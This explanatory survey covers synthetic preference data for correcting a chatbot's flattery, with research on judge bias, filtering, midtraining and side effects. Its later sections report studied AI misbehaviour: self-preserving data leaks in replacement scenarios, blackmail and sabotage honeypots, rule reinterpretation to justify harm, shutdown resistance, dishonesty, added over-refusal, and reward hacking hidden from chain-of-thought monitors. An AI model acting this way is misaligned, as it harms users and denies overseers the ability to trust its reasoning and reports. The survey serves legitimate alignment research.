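A simple bug can also make labels wrong. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an experiment in which judges chose between a true answer and a false one that a model had written. One judge chose correctly 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 examples, and a further controlled experiment seemed to confirm it. But a length limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also applied to one of the models writing the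 false answers, cutting its answers off after a few words. Correcting the limit made the gap disappear.

None of the statistical checks revealed this, because they all examined the judges' verdicts and the fault was in the text. Ballı found it by reading the raw answers and now recommends reading 15 to 20 from each generator and condition before calculating anything.

A program can check some examples automatically. Ballı also made false sentences by changing one number in each of 50 true ones, and deliberately left 20 unchanged. A program that compared the two versions caught all 20. For the business-plan complaint, a program could take a sound plan, such as the office cleaner's, in which the contracts are worth twice their costs, and change the figures so that they are worth half their costs. The generator would write the user's message around those figures, and the developer would know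 which plans should fail.

Difficult pairs need more care. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates tests for judges, checked 120 pairs by hand, found that the mislabeled and ambiguous ones were concentrated among the hardest, and removed the hardest 5%. A pair containing a plan for seventeen dogs when the van needs nineteen would probably fall into that group, and showing it to the adviser would be better than deleting it.

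### Traces of the generator

Even a well-labeled dataset carries the habits of the model that wrote it. Researchers first worried about an extreme version of this, now known as model collapse. A widely discussed 2024 result showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the less common parts of language. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work on when this happens and on preventing it by mixing in real data. The term "model collapse" now has several inconsistent definitions. Correcting one complaint usually takes a single round of training, so in practice it matters more which habits that one round passes on.

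In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on answers to the same questions from three sources: a Llama model, a mix of four models, and people. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty.

The original 8-billion-parameter model gave its own answers an average perplexity of 1.30. After fine-tuning on Llama's answers, the model's output was slightly more predictable to the original, with a perplexity of 1.26. The figure was 1.38 after fine-tuning on the mix and 2.68 after fine-tuning on human answers. Fine-tuning on the mix also made the model better at predicting human text than fine-tuning on Llama's answers alone did.

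They also measured *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favor its own writing. The models compared news summaries in pairs, and the score was the average preference for Llama's summaries minus the average for everyone else's:

| Fine-tuning data | 8B judge | 70B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One source | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Several sources | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
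| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

The ranges cover generators of different sizes. Using several sources helped a little, and human data seems to have almost eliminated the problem. But after training on human data, the 8B judge chose each source's summaries almost exactly half the time, as it would if it chose at random, so it may have lost its ability to judge along with its bias. The single source was also a Llama model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of learning from a closely related model.

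### Judges that favor a relative's student

A judge can also favor a model that learned from the judge's own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers. The same three models also judged the students against each other.

Let $w$ be the share of contests that a student wins when its own teacher is the judge, and $w'$ the share when the other student's teacher is. The leakage score is the average over the two students of

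$$\frac{w - w'}{w + w'}$$

If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the leakage score is 20%. Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%, but students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage.

The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students depended on how closely the generator and judge were related:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
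| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

When the teachers only chose between the two responses in each pair for DPO, the score was 5.2%, so labeling responses apparently causes much less leakage than writing them. Leakage was also greater on subjective questions than on math, which is a problem when the complaint is about flattery.

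The judges generally couldn't recognize their students' work when asked, but a small classifier identified the right student out of three 82% of the time, so the students had evidently picked up recognizable habits. When the researchers had another model remove stylistic cues from the responses, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini. Ordinary paraphrasing didn't help in a separate test that compared GPT-4's errors with human verdicts. Correcting for the bias, as estimated on a held-out set, reduced it from 17.8 points to 7.3.

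Leakage may account for part of TaP's success. Its student models were trained on GPT-4's answers, and one of the two judges was GPT-4o. For all five models, TaP's advantage over the dataset of 3.6 million examples was smaller when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. The advantage vanished for Llama 3.1 8B and became a small disadvantage for Gemma 2 9B. This may be because DeepSeek-V3's scores are less spread out, but it is still sensible to test a chatbot with a judge from a different model family than the generator.

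### The trap in filtering

Filtering works well against accidents such as refusals, cut-off replies and botched labels, but not against a misreading of the behavior description that the generator and the filter share.

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 pairs about business plans. In 1,000 of them, something has gone wrong by accident. In another 1,000, the chosen reply encourages a plan that makes a tiny profit, because the generator doesn't know that the adviser judges plans by whether a bank would lend against them. The filter doesn't know this either. It removes 90% of the accidents and 5% of everything else:

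| | Before filtering | After filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good pairs | 8,000 | 7,600 |
| Accidents | 1,000 | 100 |
| Misread pairs | 1,000 | 950 |
| Misread share | 10% | 11% |

The filtered data looks much cleaner, but examples that reflect the model's misreading of the description now make up a larger share of it. A second filter that misreads the description the same way would remove more of the accidental errors and raise that share again.

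Something similar may have happened in *PADMÉ*. After the first filter, Chang and colleagues applied a second that used the same model that had written the instructions for good and bad behavior. The second filter rejected ten more pairs, but people agreed with the label on eight of them. Of the 104 pairs that passed both filters, 16 had labels that the human majority rejected. This is only weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the first filter had already removed the easiest errors.

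The best judges share many of their mistakes even when they come from different companies, so combining them doesn't solve this problem. On one of the two datasets that Hossain and colleagues used to compare GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The best models shared far fewer errors with small open models. The majority vote of a panel that mixed large and small models was less accurate than that of the three on the same dataset (91.5% against 93.3%), but more accurate on the other (71.3% against 68.0%). Adding small models may therefore help, and a developer could also use their disagreements with the large ones to choose which pairs a person should read.

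The developer can also change the filter's question. If the developer asks "Does the chosen reply follow the instruction?", the filter may interpret the complaint the same way the generator did. The developer could instead ask "Would a bank lend against this plan, and does the reply make that clear?", which applies the adviser's standard, but the developer has to learn that standard from the adviser first.

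### An audit of 50 pairs

One person can check for most of these faults in about two hours by reading 50 pairs drawn at random from the in-scope data that will go into training. The reader should see the raw text, including the end of every reply.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tally the businesses and their flaws | Twenty of the plans are coffee shops with high rent | A longer list of situations |
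| Imagine a client typing the message | Every user supplies a full set of costs | Real messages, or messier rewrites |
| Redo the arithmetic | A "hopeless" plan makes money | Figures that a program sets |
| Read the rejected reply | It refuses, stops halfway, mentions the flaw or gushes absurdly | The chatbot's own replies |
| Read the chosen reply | It criticizes the logo and misses the lease | Clearer instructions for the reviser |
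| Guess the chosen reply from its first sentence | The guess is right far more than half the time | Replies with matching openings |

The tally comes first because judging conversations one at a time can miss patterns across the whole set, as *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns. For example, a coffee shop is realistic in any one conversation, so the problem only shows when many conversations include one. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) lists signs that help distinguish invented messages from real ones. Real users want to get something done, leave out context, and write anything from three words to a ramble. Invented messages often read like exam questions, with every angle covered.

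For the guessing test, someone other than the reader should hide the labels and shuffle each pair beforehand. A reader guessing at random would get 32 or more out of 50 right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the openings reveal the answer.

A fault that affects 1% of the data has only a 39% chance of appearing among the 50 pairs, so a clean sample doesn't rule out rare problems.

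A developer can run most of this audit alone, but the adviser should read some of the pairs too, because the developer may share the generator's misreading. It helps if the adviser writes a short reason beside each bad pair instead of only marking it with a cross. For example, if a reply praises a barely profitable bakery, the note "no bank would touch this" helps the developer look for the same fault in the other ten thousand pairs.

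## Adding the reasons behind the description

A note such as "no bank would touch this" gives the developer a reason, but a preference pair records only which reply was preferred. The missing reason matters when the chatbot meets a case unlike the ones it trained on. Suppose that in every pair, a frank reply beats a flattering one about a plan that can't cover its costs. The chatbot could rank every pair correctly under the principle that people shouldn't stake their savings on a bad plan, or under the principle that people should learn to check their own figures. But the two principles would lead to different replies to a fifteen-year-old whose lemonade stand will lose $12.

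The developer could add lemonade stands to the data, but there will always be another case nobody thought of. In 2026 several groups tried training models on the reasons as well as the examples.

### Identical examples, different values

An experiment about cheese shows that the same examples can fit several different reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which the chatbot expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it's cheap, because it's American, or just because they like it.

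Before the cheese conversations, one copy had trained on documents about a spec that based the cheese preferences on affordability, and the other had trained on documents about a spec that based them on pro-American values. A language model wrote the documents, which resembled ordinary web text rather than conversations. After the cheese conversations, the affordability model preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the pro-America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

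*Midtraining* is an extra training stage after the initial training on a huge body of text and before fine-tuning. The model is meant to learn what the spec requires and why from the midtraining documents, then learn to act accordingly from the fine-tuning conversations.

There is a simpler possible explanation, which is that reading about American values makes a model more pro-American whether or not it ever sees the cheese conversations. To separate the two, write $T$ for how strongly a model shows the value in the new domains. The documents change how the model learns from the cheese only if this quantity is positive:

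$$\big[T(\text{documents and cheese}) - T(\text{cheese only})\big] - \big[T(\text{documents only}) - T(\text{neither})\big]$$

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on six models as closely as the published material allowed. Of the twelve results (two values per model), six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the strongest effect for America and Mistral-Nemo the strongest for affordability, but neither showed an effect for the other value. So the documents can influence what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but a developer can't count on it with models of this size.

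### Harmful actions in unfamiliar situations

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model managing a company's email came across messages suggesting that the company might replace it. It could then prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were short chats with nothing like this in them.

The spec for this experiment included reasons for a model to accept being replaced. For example, fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and a model usually knows too little to be sure that a good end justifies a harmful act.

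The researchers compared midtraining with *deliberative alignment*, a method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policies, then writes out its reasoning and a response. Training uses the prompt, the reasoning and the response but leaves out the policies, so the model has to learn to recall and apply them without a reminder. Here are the rates of harmful actions:

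| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the published models and got similar figures. The comparison is a little unfair to deliberative alignment, because Li and colleagues used only its supervised stage and left out the reinforcement learning that follows.

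The advantage also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. The researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. When the examples included reasoning, Qwen3 with midtraining needed only about a tenth as many to achieve comparable results. But with enough of these examples, the model without midtraining caught up, and both took almost no harmful actions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining might not add much when developers do a lot of reasoning training.

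*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) gives some support to this doubt. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, including why each AI avoided the alternative. After reasoning training, the model did no better in tests of autonomous work than one trained without the documents. However, the documents were mostly made-up scenarios about AIs in general and didn't explain a spec. The researchers also did no alignment fine-tuning afterward, the stage that midtraining is supposed to make more effective.

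Midtraining may make a correction last longer. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) continued training two of the published Qwen3 models on ordinary questions. At the worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement in behavior, while the midtrained one had lost 39%. Each result comes from a single run.

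They also found that the published models had become worse at difficult science questions. They attribute this to the fine-tuning responses, which Claude had written in a style unfamiliar to Qwen. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions recovered most of the lost ability and kept the good behavior. Replaying old answers had limited the spread of the goblins in a similar way.

### More rules or more reasons

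Reasons make a description longer, and a developer could use the same space for more detailed rules. Rules have the advantage that a judge can check them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's constitution in which Anthropic concedes that rules are predictable but objects that they "fail to anticipate every situation".

Li and colleagues tested this with three specs that shared the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added the values behind each rule, and a third, of the same length as the second, added subrules. All three produced equal amounts of training data. Both additions reduced harmful actions, so detailed rules aren't a waste of effort. Reasons did more to prevent what the researchers call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify doing harm:

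| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A later experiment found no such benefit. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model on each of three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from a rule about supporting America. They then rewarded the resulting models for breaking the rule against causing harm.

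All three models ended up about equally harmful. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model with reasons did this about as often as the others.

The study trained only one model on each constitution, and the reasons it used were odd. The model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason doesn't help decide whether a shiv counts as serious harm. A reason like "clients sign leases they can't get out of" is more useful because it identifies what makes one case worse than another. But the study is also a warning that a model can find arguments for getting around a rule, even one that comes with a reason, if training rewards it for doing so.

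### Good behavior with an explanation

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that explanations made a large difference even without midtraining. The researchers tested models with honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on good behavior in similar scenarios. They collected about 10,000 conversations and used a judge to exclude any in which the model misbehaved. Although the remaining conversations closely resembled the test, training on them reduced misbehavior only to 15%.

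Next, the researchers generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They deleted the instructions before training. The model behaved well, as it had in the earlier conversations, but it now also discussed the ethics of the situation. This discussion appeared in the responses themselves because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. Training on these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

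They then tried conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior to about 1%, as low as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot conversations did, even though the advice looked much less like the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

To produce the advice, Claude took a section of its constitution, invented a dilemma, wrote and improved the user's message, and drafted a response. Finally, it rewrote the response with that section in view. The trained model misbehaved in 19% of the scenarios when the researchers skipped this last step, but in only 2% when they skipped just the step of improving the user's message. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to spend it on revising the responses.

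These comparisons don't prove that the reasons made the difference, because a rewrite can improve a response in other ways. De la Fuente and Conmy ran a more controlled test with a trivial behavior. They trained a small model to put a box around its final answers to math problems, then asked it non-math questions, such as what gift to buy. The table shows how often it boxed its answers to those questions.

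| What the training responses contained | Boxed answers outside math |
| --- | --- |
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |

The sentence about boxes worked best, but an irrelevant sentence produced about 60% as much improvement, and the researchers can't explain why. The sentence about boxes also states how widely the behavior applies rather than what it's for, so it isn't a reason in the usual sense. Some of the benefit researchers attribute to reasons may therefore come from stating the scope, or just from adding text to the responses.

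### Separating the values from the writing style

One way to rule out such explanations is to train on similar text without the values. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, did this with two sets of documents. One came from Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026), and the other from a made-up handbook on careful work that had no ethical content. Claude Opus 5 processed both in the same way:

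1. It extracted principles from each section.
2. It invented scenarios that put pressure on each principle.
3. It wrote a conversation giving advice, or a story about an AI character, for each scenario. For the conversations, it also made the user's message more realistic and responded again with the relevant section in view.
4. It scored every document for quality and consistency with the source, and filters removed the unsuitable ones.

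Each source produced about 18,000 documents, or 45 million tokens.

The researchers trained an *adapter* on each set, which is a small set of numbers that they can add to a model's weights without changing the original. Write $\Delta_C$ for the change from the constitution, $\Delta_K$ for the change from the handbook, and $W$ for the original weights. The final model uses

$$W + \alpha\,(\Delta_C - \Delta_K)$$

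Subtracting $\Delta_K$ removes effects that the two sets share, such as Claude's writing style. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and an operator can change it for each conversation without retraining.

On a 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced harmful actions and made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers, especially in long conversations. It also made the model too cautious, raising refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points at the standard strength. Adapters trained on the handbook alone had the opposite effect, so the added caution must come from the constitution documents, not the writing style. The effects were smaller and less consistent in the other models, which had up to 8 billion parameters.

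For the business-plan complaint, the control could be a guide to writing clear business letters. If training on that guide also makes the chatbot blunter, some of the bluntness comes from the generator, not the adviser's reasons.

### The complaint with its reasons

If the developer asked the adviser why the flattery matters, the complaint might become:

> It tells people their business plan is great when no bank would lend against it. I've watched clients remember the compliment, forget the numbers and sign a lease they couldn't get out of. I want them to see the biggest problem before they commit money they can't afford to lose.

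The developer's earlier condition was to name any flaw that would sink the plan and otherwise to respond as before. The reasons change what the chatbot should do in several cases:

| Prompt | Condition alone | With the adviser's reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm fifteen and my lemonade stand will lose $12 this summer. Good plan?" | Point out the loss | Encourage the stand |
| "I'm retired and can easily afford to lose $5,000 a year on a little bookshop. Thoughts?" | Point out the loss | Talk about the bookshop |
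| "My van will clear $40 a day if all my regulars stay. I sign a ten-year lease tomorrow. Excited?" | Praise the plan | Ask what happens if some regulars leave |
| "I'm quitting my job on Friday to write a novel. Will you read chapter one?" | Respond as before | Read it, and ask about savings |

If the adviser were mainly concerned that people never check their own figures, the chatbot should go through the $12 loss with the fifteen-year-old.

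The reasons also settle the tie between the blunt and warm replies about the van, because they imply that the reply should start with the numbers. But they don't determine how gentle the rest of the reply should be, and "money they can't afford to lose" is vague enough to need its own examples.

Midtraining on tens of millions of tokens would be excessive for one complaint. Anthropic's advice data is a more practical example, since its 3 million tokens equal about ten thousand replies of 300 tokens each. The developer could put the reasons in the generator's prompt, have it rewrite each chosen reply, and remove the reasons from the prompt before training. The reply should include the reason that applies to the user: "Before you sign, check the bookings. You need nineteen dogs a day and you're planning on six, and you can't hand back the lease after a bad month." This approach is inferred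 from experiments on broad values and serious misconduct, which did not test one adviser's complaint about flattery.

The judge should have the reasons behind the description too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that a reward model trained only on which response people preferred could come to match their verdicts more closely while its reasons matched theirs less. Training on both verdicts and reasons brought the model's reasons closer to people's.

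### Misread, outvoted and invented reasons

A model can misread a reason as easily as a rule. A generator might conclude from "money they can't afford to lose" that the chatbot should discourage anyone from taking a risk, including the office cleaner with four signed contracts. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found that different models can produce different labels from the same principles, because the principles don't settle what to do when they conflict or don't quite fit. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that models required to state the principles behind their behavior often gave ones that sounded sensible but were too vague to rule anything out. The researchers got better results by asking for specific criteria for when to refuse. The adviser's reasons should therefore supplement the condition about fatal flaws, not replace it.

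A few contrary examples can override even a reason that a model understands well. Baines and colleagues created a fictional shipping business in which a model could assign crews according to a charter or simply pick the cheapest. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on cases where both methods gave the same answer. When the methods later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples were changed to favor the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

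They found a weaker version of this effect when they added contrary examples to Li and colleagues' method on Qwen2.5. With 2% of the examples reversed, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, though the rate without midtraining was 65%. In the business-plan data, a few hundred pairs that reward praise for a barely profitable bakery might undo much of what the model had learned from the adviser's reasons.

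Most of the favorable evidence also comes from one company. Anthropic produced *Teaching Claude Why*, and *Model Spec Midtraining* and *Constitutional Adapters* came out of its fellowship program. Despite the progress on its original tests, Anthropic still finds concerning behavior when it explores new simulated settings.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), which describes similar training on Gemini 3 Flash, offers some support. Example conversations improved the model's behavior on all four safety tests, and midtraining helped on most of them. But the team spent many weeks getting midtraining to work on the model, and early versions often damaged its other abilities. Some of the models could list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

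The team also trained one model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and it began doing so even for "What is 1+1?" Every training example had been reasonable, but too many showed the model asking and too few showed it simply answering. If every document about the adviser's reasons ends with a disastrous lease, the chatbot could likewise learn to predict disaster. Some documents should show a sound plan and explain why the same reasons support praising it.

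If the complaint contains no reasons, the developer might also have a language model make them up. The reasons will probably sound convincing, but *JPO* (2026), which trains models to predict the outcomes of criminal cases, shows how this can go wrong. A teacher model that could see the correct judgment wrote explanations for the training data, and it tended to work backward from the judgment. When the researchers made the teacher reason forward from the facts, the trained model predicted criminal sentences better. Its answers also changed more reliably in the right direction when legal experts altered a decisive fact, such as the severity of an injury.

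The developer can use the same kind of test on the adviser's complaint. Suppose a language model has guessed that the problem is the lease. The developer could show the adviser the same flattering reply about the van, but with the plan changed so that the client can return the van at any time for free. If the adviser still objects just as strongly, the lease isn't the whole reason, and the developer should find out what else the adviser objects to before generating any data.

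## Side effects that the description never mentioned

Even if the adviser has confirmed the reasons and approved every pair, training can cause *side effects*, which are changes in how the chatbot behaves in conversations that have nothing to do with business plans. For example, the chatbot might start misreporting its own work or apologizing whenever a user disagrees, and nobody would think to test for these changes after reading the complaint. Becoming harsh about sound plans is an overcorrection rather than a side effect, because it falls within the topic of the complaint.

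### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on insecure code. The models became broadly *misaligned*, meaning they behaved in ways their developers and users wouldn't want, even in reply to prompts unrelated to coding. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later example, in which a model trained on outdated bird names acted as if it lived in the 19th century.

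One explanation is that a model learns about many kinds of characters from its pretraining text. Training that strengthens one behavior may then select a character who behaves that way, along with that character's other habits. For instance, a programmer who keeps giving people insecure code may well be careless or malicious in other ways.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a made-up character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. They trained two models on documents about Ducky, and neither behaved like Ducky afterward. Then they fine-tuned both models on science answers in the rubber-duck style, with nothing about friendship in them. The models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on models that hadn't been trained on the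 documents.

The researchers repeated this with two other characters. Across all three characters and both models, the behavior the fine-tuning never targeted appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to questions designed to bring it out.

The link was quite specific. When one of the models learned to explain science like a teacher instead of a duck, it never discouraged friendships. Two links could also combine. The researchers added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning only on science explanations in the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its responses, although no document had paired that style with whisky.

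If a developer writes documents about the adviser's reasons, and the frank adviser in them is also contemptuous of young people, later training on frank replies could bring out the contempt. This is an inference from made-up characters, but it takes little work to check what else the documents' characters do.

### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with side effects like these, too few to test theories about them. Ye and colleagues automated the search and released 6,575. They looked for three properties:

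- **Elicitation.** Training on the data must make a model show some behavior more often. The researchers gave the trained model 75 to 96 prompts for each behavior, and a judge scored how clearly each response showed it, from 0 to 1. The average had to exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the original model.
- **Naturalness.** The data must read like ordinary training data. A judge looked at two datasets at a time and picked the more realistic one. A Bradley-Terry model then turned these choices into ratings.
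- **Surprise.** Someone who reads the data shouldn't expect the side effect. To measure this, the researchers showed the data to language models acting as auditors. In one version, an auditor listed four possible side effects and a judge compared them with the real one. In the other, three auditors each picked a behavior from a list, and the score was the share who picked the wrong one.

The collection has at least 517 datasets for each of eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and preferring academia. Many look as natural to the judge as a real dataset that developers use for fine-tuning. For 20% of the collection, all three auditors picked the wrong behavior from a list that they knew included the right one.

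One of these datasets contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. This dataset would probably have passed the 50-pair audit suggested for the business-plan data, because a dataset can have this effect without any single example being wrong.

A developer can't infer from the size of the collection how likely an ordinary dataset is to have a side effect, because the researchers were searching for datasets that did. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. Each dataset had only about 150 examples, which were demonstrations instead of preference pairs. But preference pairs can also have side effects. Blank and colleagues found that training on apparently neutral pairs made a model give in to users.

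### Can a reader predict the side effect?

Ye and colleagues gave 64 of the datasets to 25 machine learning researchers, who chose which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. Participants saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. Four participants missed an obvious case included as an attention check, so the analysis covers the other 21 participants' 168 predictions.

Many of the datasets turned out to cause more than one behavior. Ye and colleagues therefore counted an answer as correct if the dataset caused that behavior at all, which made a random guess right half the time. Under a stricter rule, only the behavior that the search had targeted counts:

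| Who predicted | Any behavior the data caused | Targeted behavior only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers barely beat chance. They seem to have tried, spending a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset, and they were more accurate when they felt more confident.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% overstates its skill. When the model didn't name the targeted behavior, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time without reading anything would have scored about 67%, slightly better than the human experts. The 57% in the last column is better evidence of skill because it's more than four times the rate for guessing.

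The test was also easier than a developer's real task. Every dataset had a side effect, so the results don't show how often a model would raise a false alarm about harmless data. The correct answer was also always on a list of eight. When an auditor had to write its own list of four side effects, none matched the target for 19% of the collection.

### What happened with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a side effect in a released model. Andon Labs, an outside tester, ran Opus 4.8 through Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a retail business, and found no clear instances of the concerning behavior that other recent Claude models had shown there.

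Anthropic attributes the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to training. Opus 4.7 was given training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so it left the training out for Opus 4.8. The new model didn't misbehave in the simulation as Opus 4.7 had, but it was more susceptible to scammers and less able to negotiate good deals with other agents. In May 2026, Anthropic was still working on training that would improve business skills without causing dishonesty.

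That explanation gives no figures, and "contributed" allows for other causes. It also doesn't separate the business training from the training against adversarial agents. Ye and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing the cause as a business-skill dataset that looked like ordinary training data and whose effect was discovered after deployment. Opus 4.8 was also more honest than Opus 4.7 in most of Anthropic's other tests, but the two models differ in many ways, so the removal may not be the reason.

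The adviser's data is also about business. It may not have this effect, since it teaches candor, but the people who trained Opus 4.7 presumably didn't expect dishonesty either.

### Training against the mention of a behavior

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. While considering the dog-grooming van, the chatbot might write, "The numbers don't work, but this user is excited, so I'll stay positive." That sentence would be very useful because it would suggest that the chatbot noticed the flaw and chose to please the user anyway, which the developer couldn't learn from the complaint alone. The developer would also be tempted to penalize the sentence, since it shows the behavior the adviser objects to.

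Google did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the terms would have thought the penalty was working.

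Write $B$ for the number of shortcuts and $s$ for the share that the model takes silently. A monitor that reads the reasoning can find at most

$$V = B(1 - s)$$

A penalty on mentions rewards the model for lowering $V$. The model can do that by taking fewer shortcuts, which lowers $B$, or by keeping quiet about them, which raises $s$. If the number of shortcuts in Google's run grew in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end:

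| | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled.

Google also had a comparable run in which the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first. The comparison covers only mentions, so the 26% rise in hacking itself may have had another cause. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

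Hiding the reasoning from the judge may not prevent the penalty from affecting it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple environments where a model was penalized for mentioning a certain kind of cheating, but only in its final output. The mention also disappeared from its reasoning.

Preference pairs can contain the same mistake. Suppose the chatbot has praised the van plan and the user asks, "Did you actually check my numbers?" One possible reply is "No, I was trying to be encouraging," and the other is "Yes, and they look solid!" A judge told to penalize flattery might reject the first reply because it mentions flattery. The chatbot would then learn to hide the fault that the adviser wanted to remove. In a better pair, the preferred reply would have the chatbot admit that it hadn't checked the numbers and then go through them.

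### Looking for side effects before training

Current models predict side effects better than experts do, so a developer can show a frontier model a sample of the pairs and ask what else training on them might change. The answers are most useful as a list of things to test later, and they aren't enough to call the data safe. Ye and colleagues found that larger models weren't always better at making these predictions.

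Another possibility is to train a small, cheap model on the data first. Ye and colleagues found all their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, then trained five other models on them. In a model eight times larger, 82% of the datasets still increased the behavior. When all three auditors had missed the behavior, only 53% of the datasets caused it in all five models, compared with 84% when the auditors had predicted it. The collection includes only datasets that affected the small model, so it can't be used to estimate how often a side effect would appear in a large model but not in a small one.

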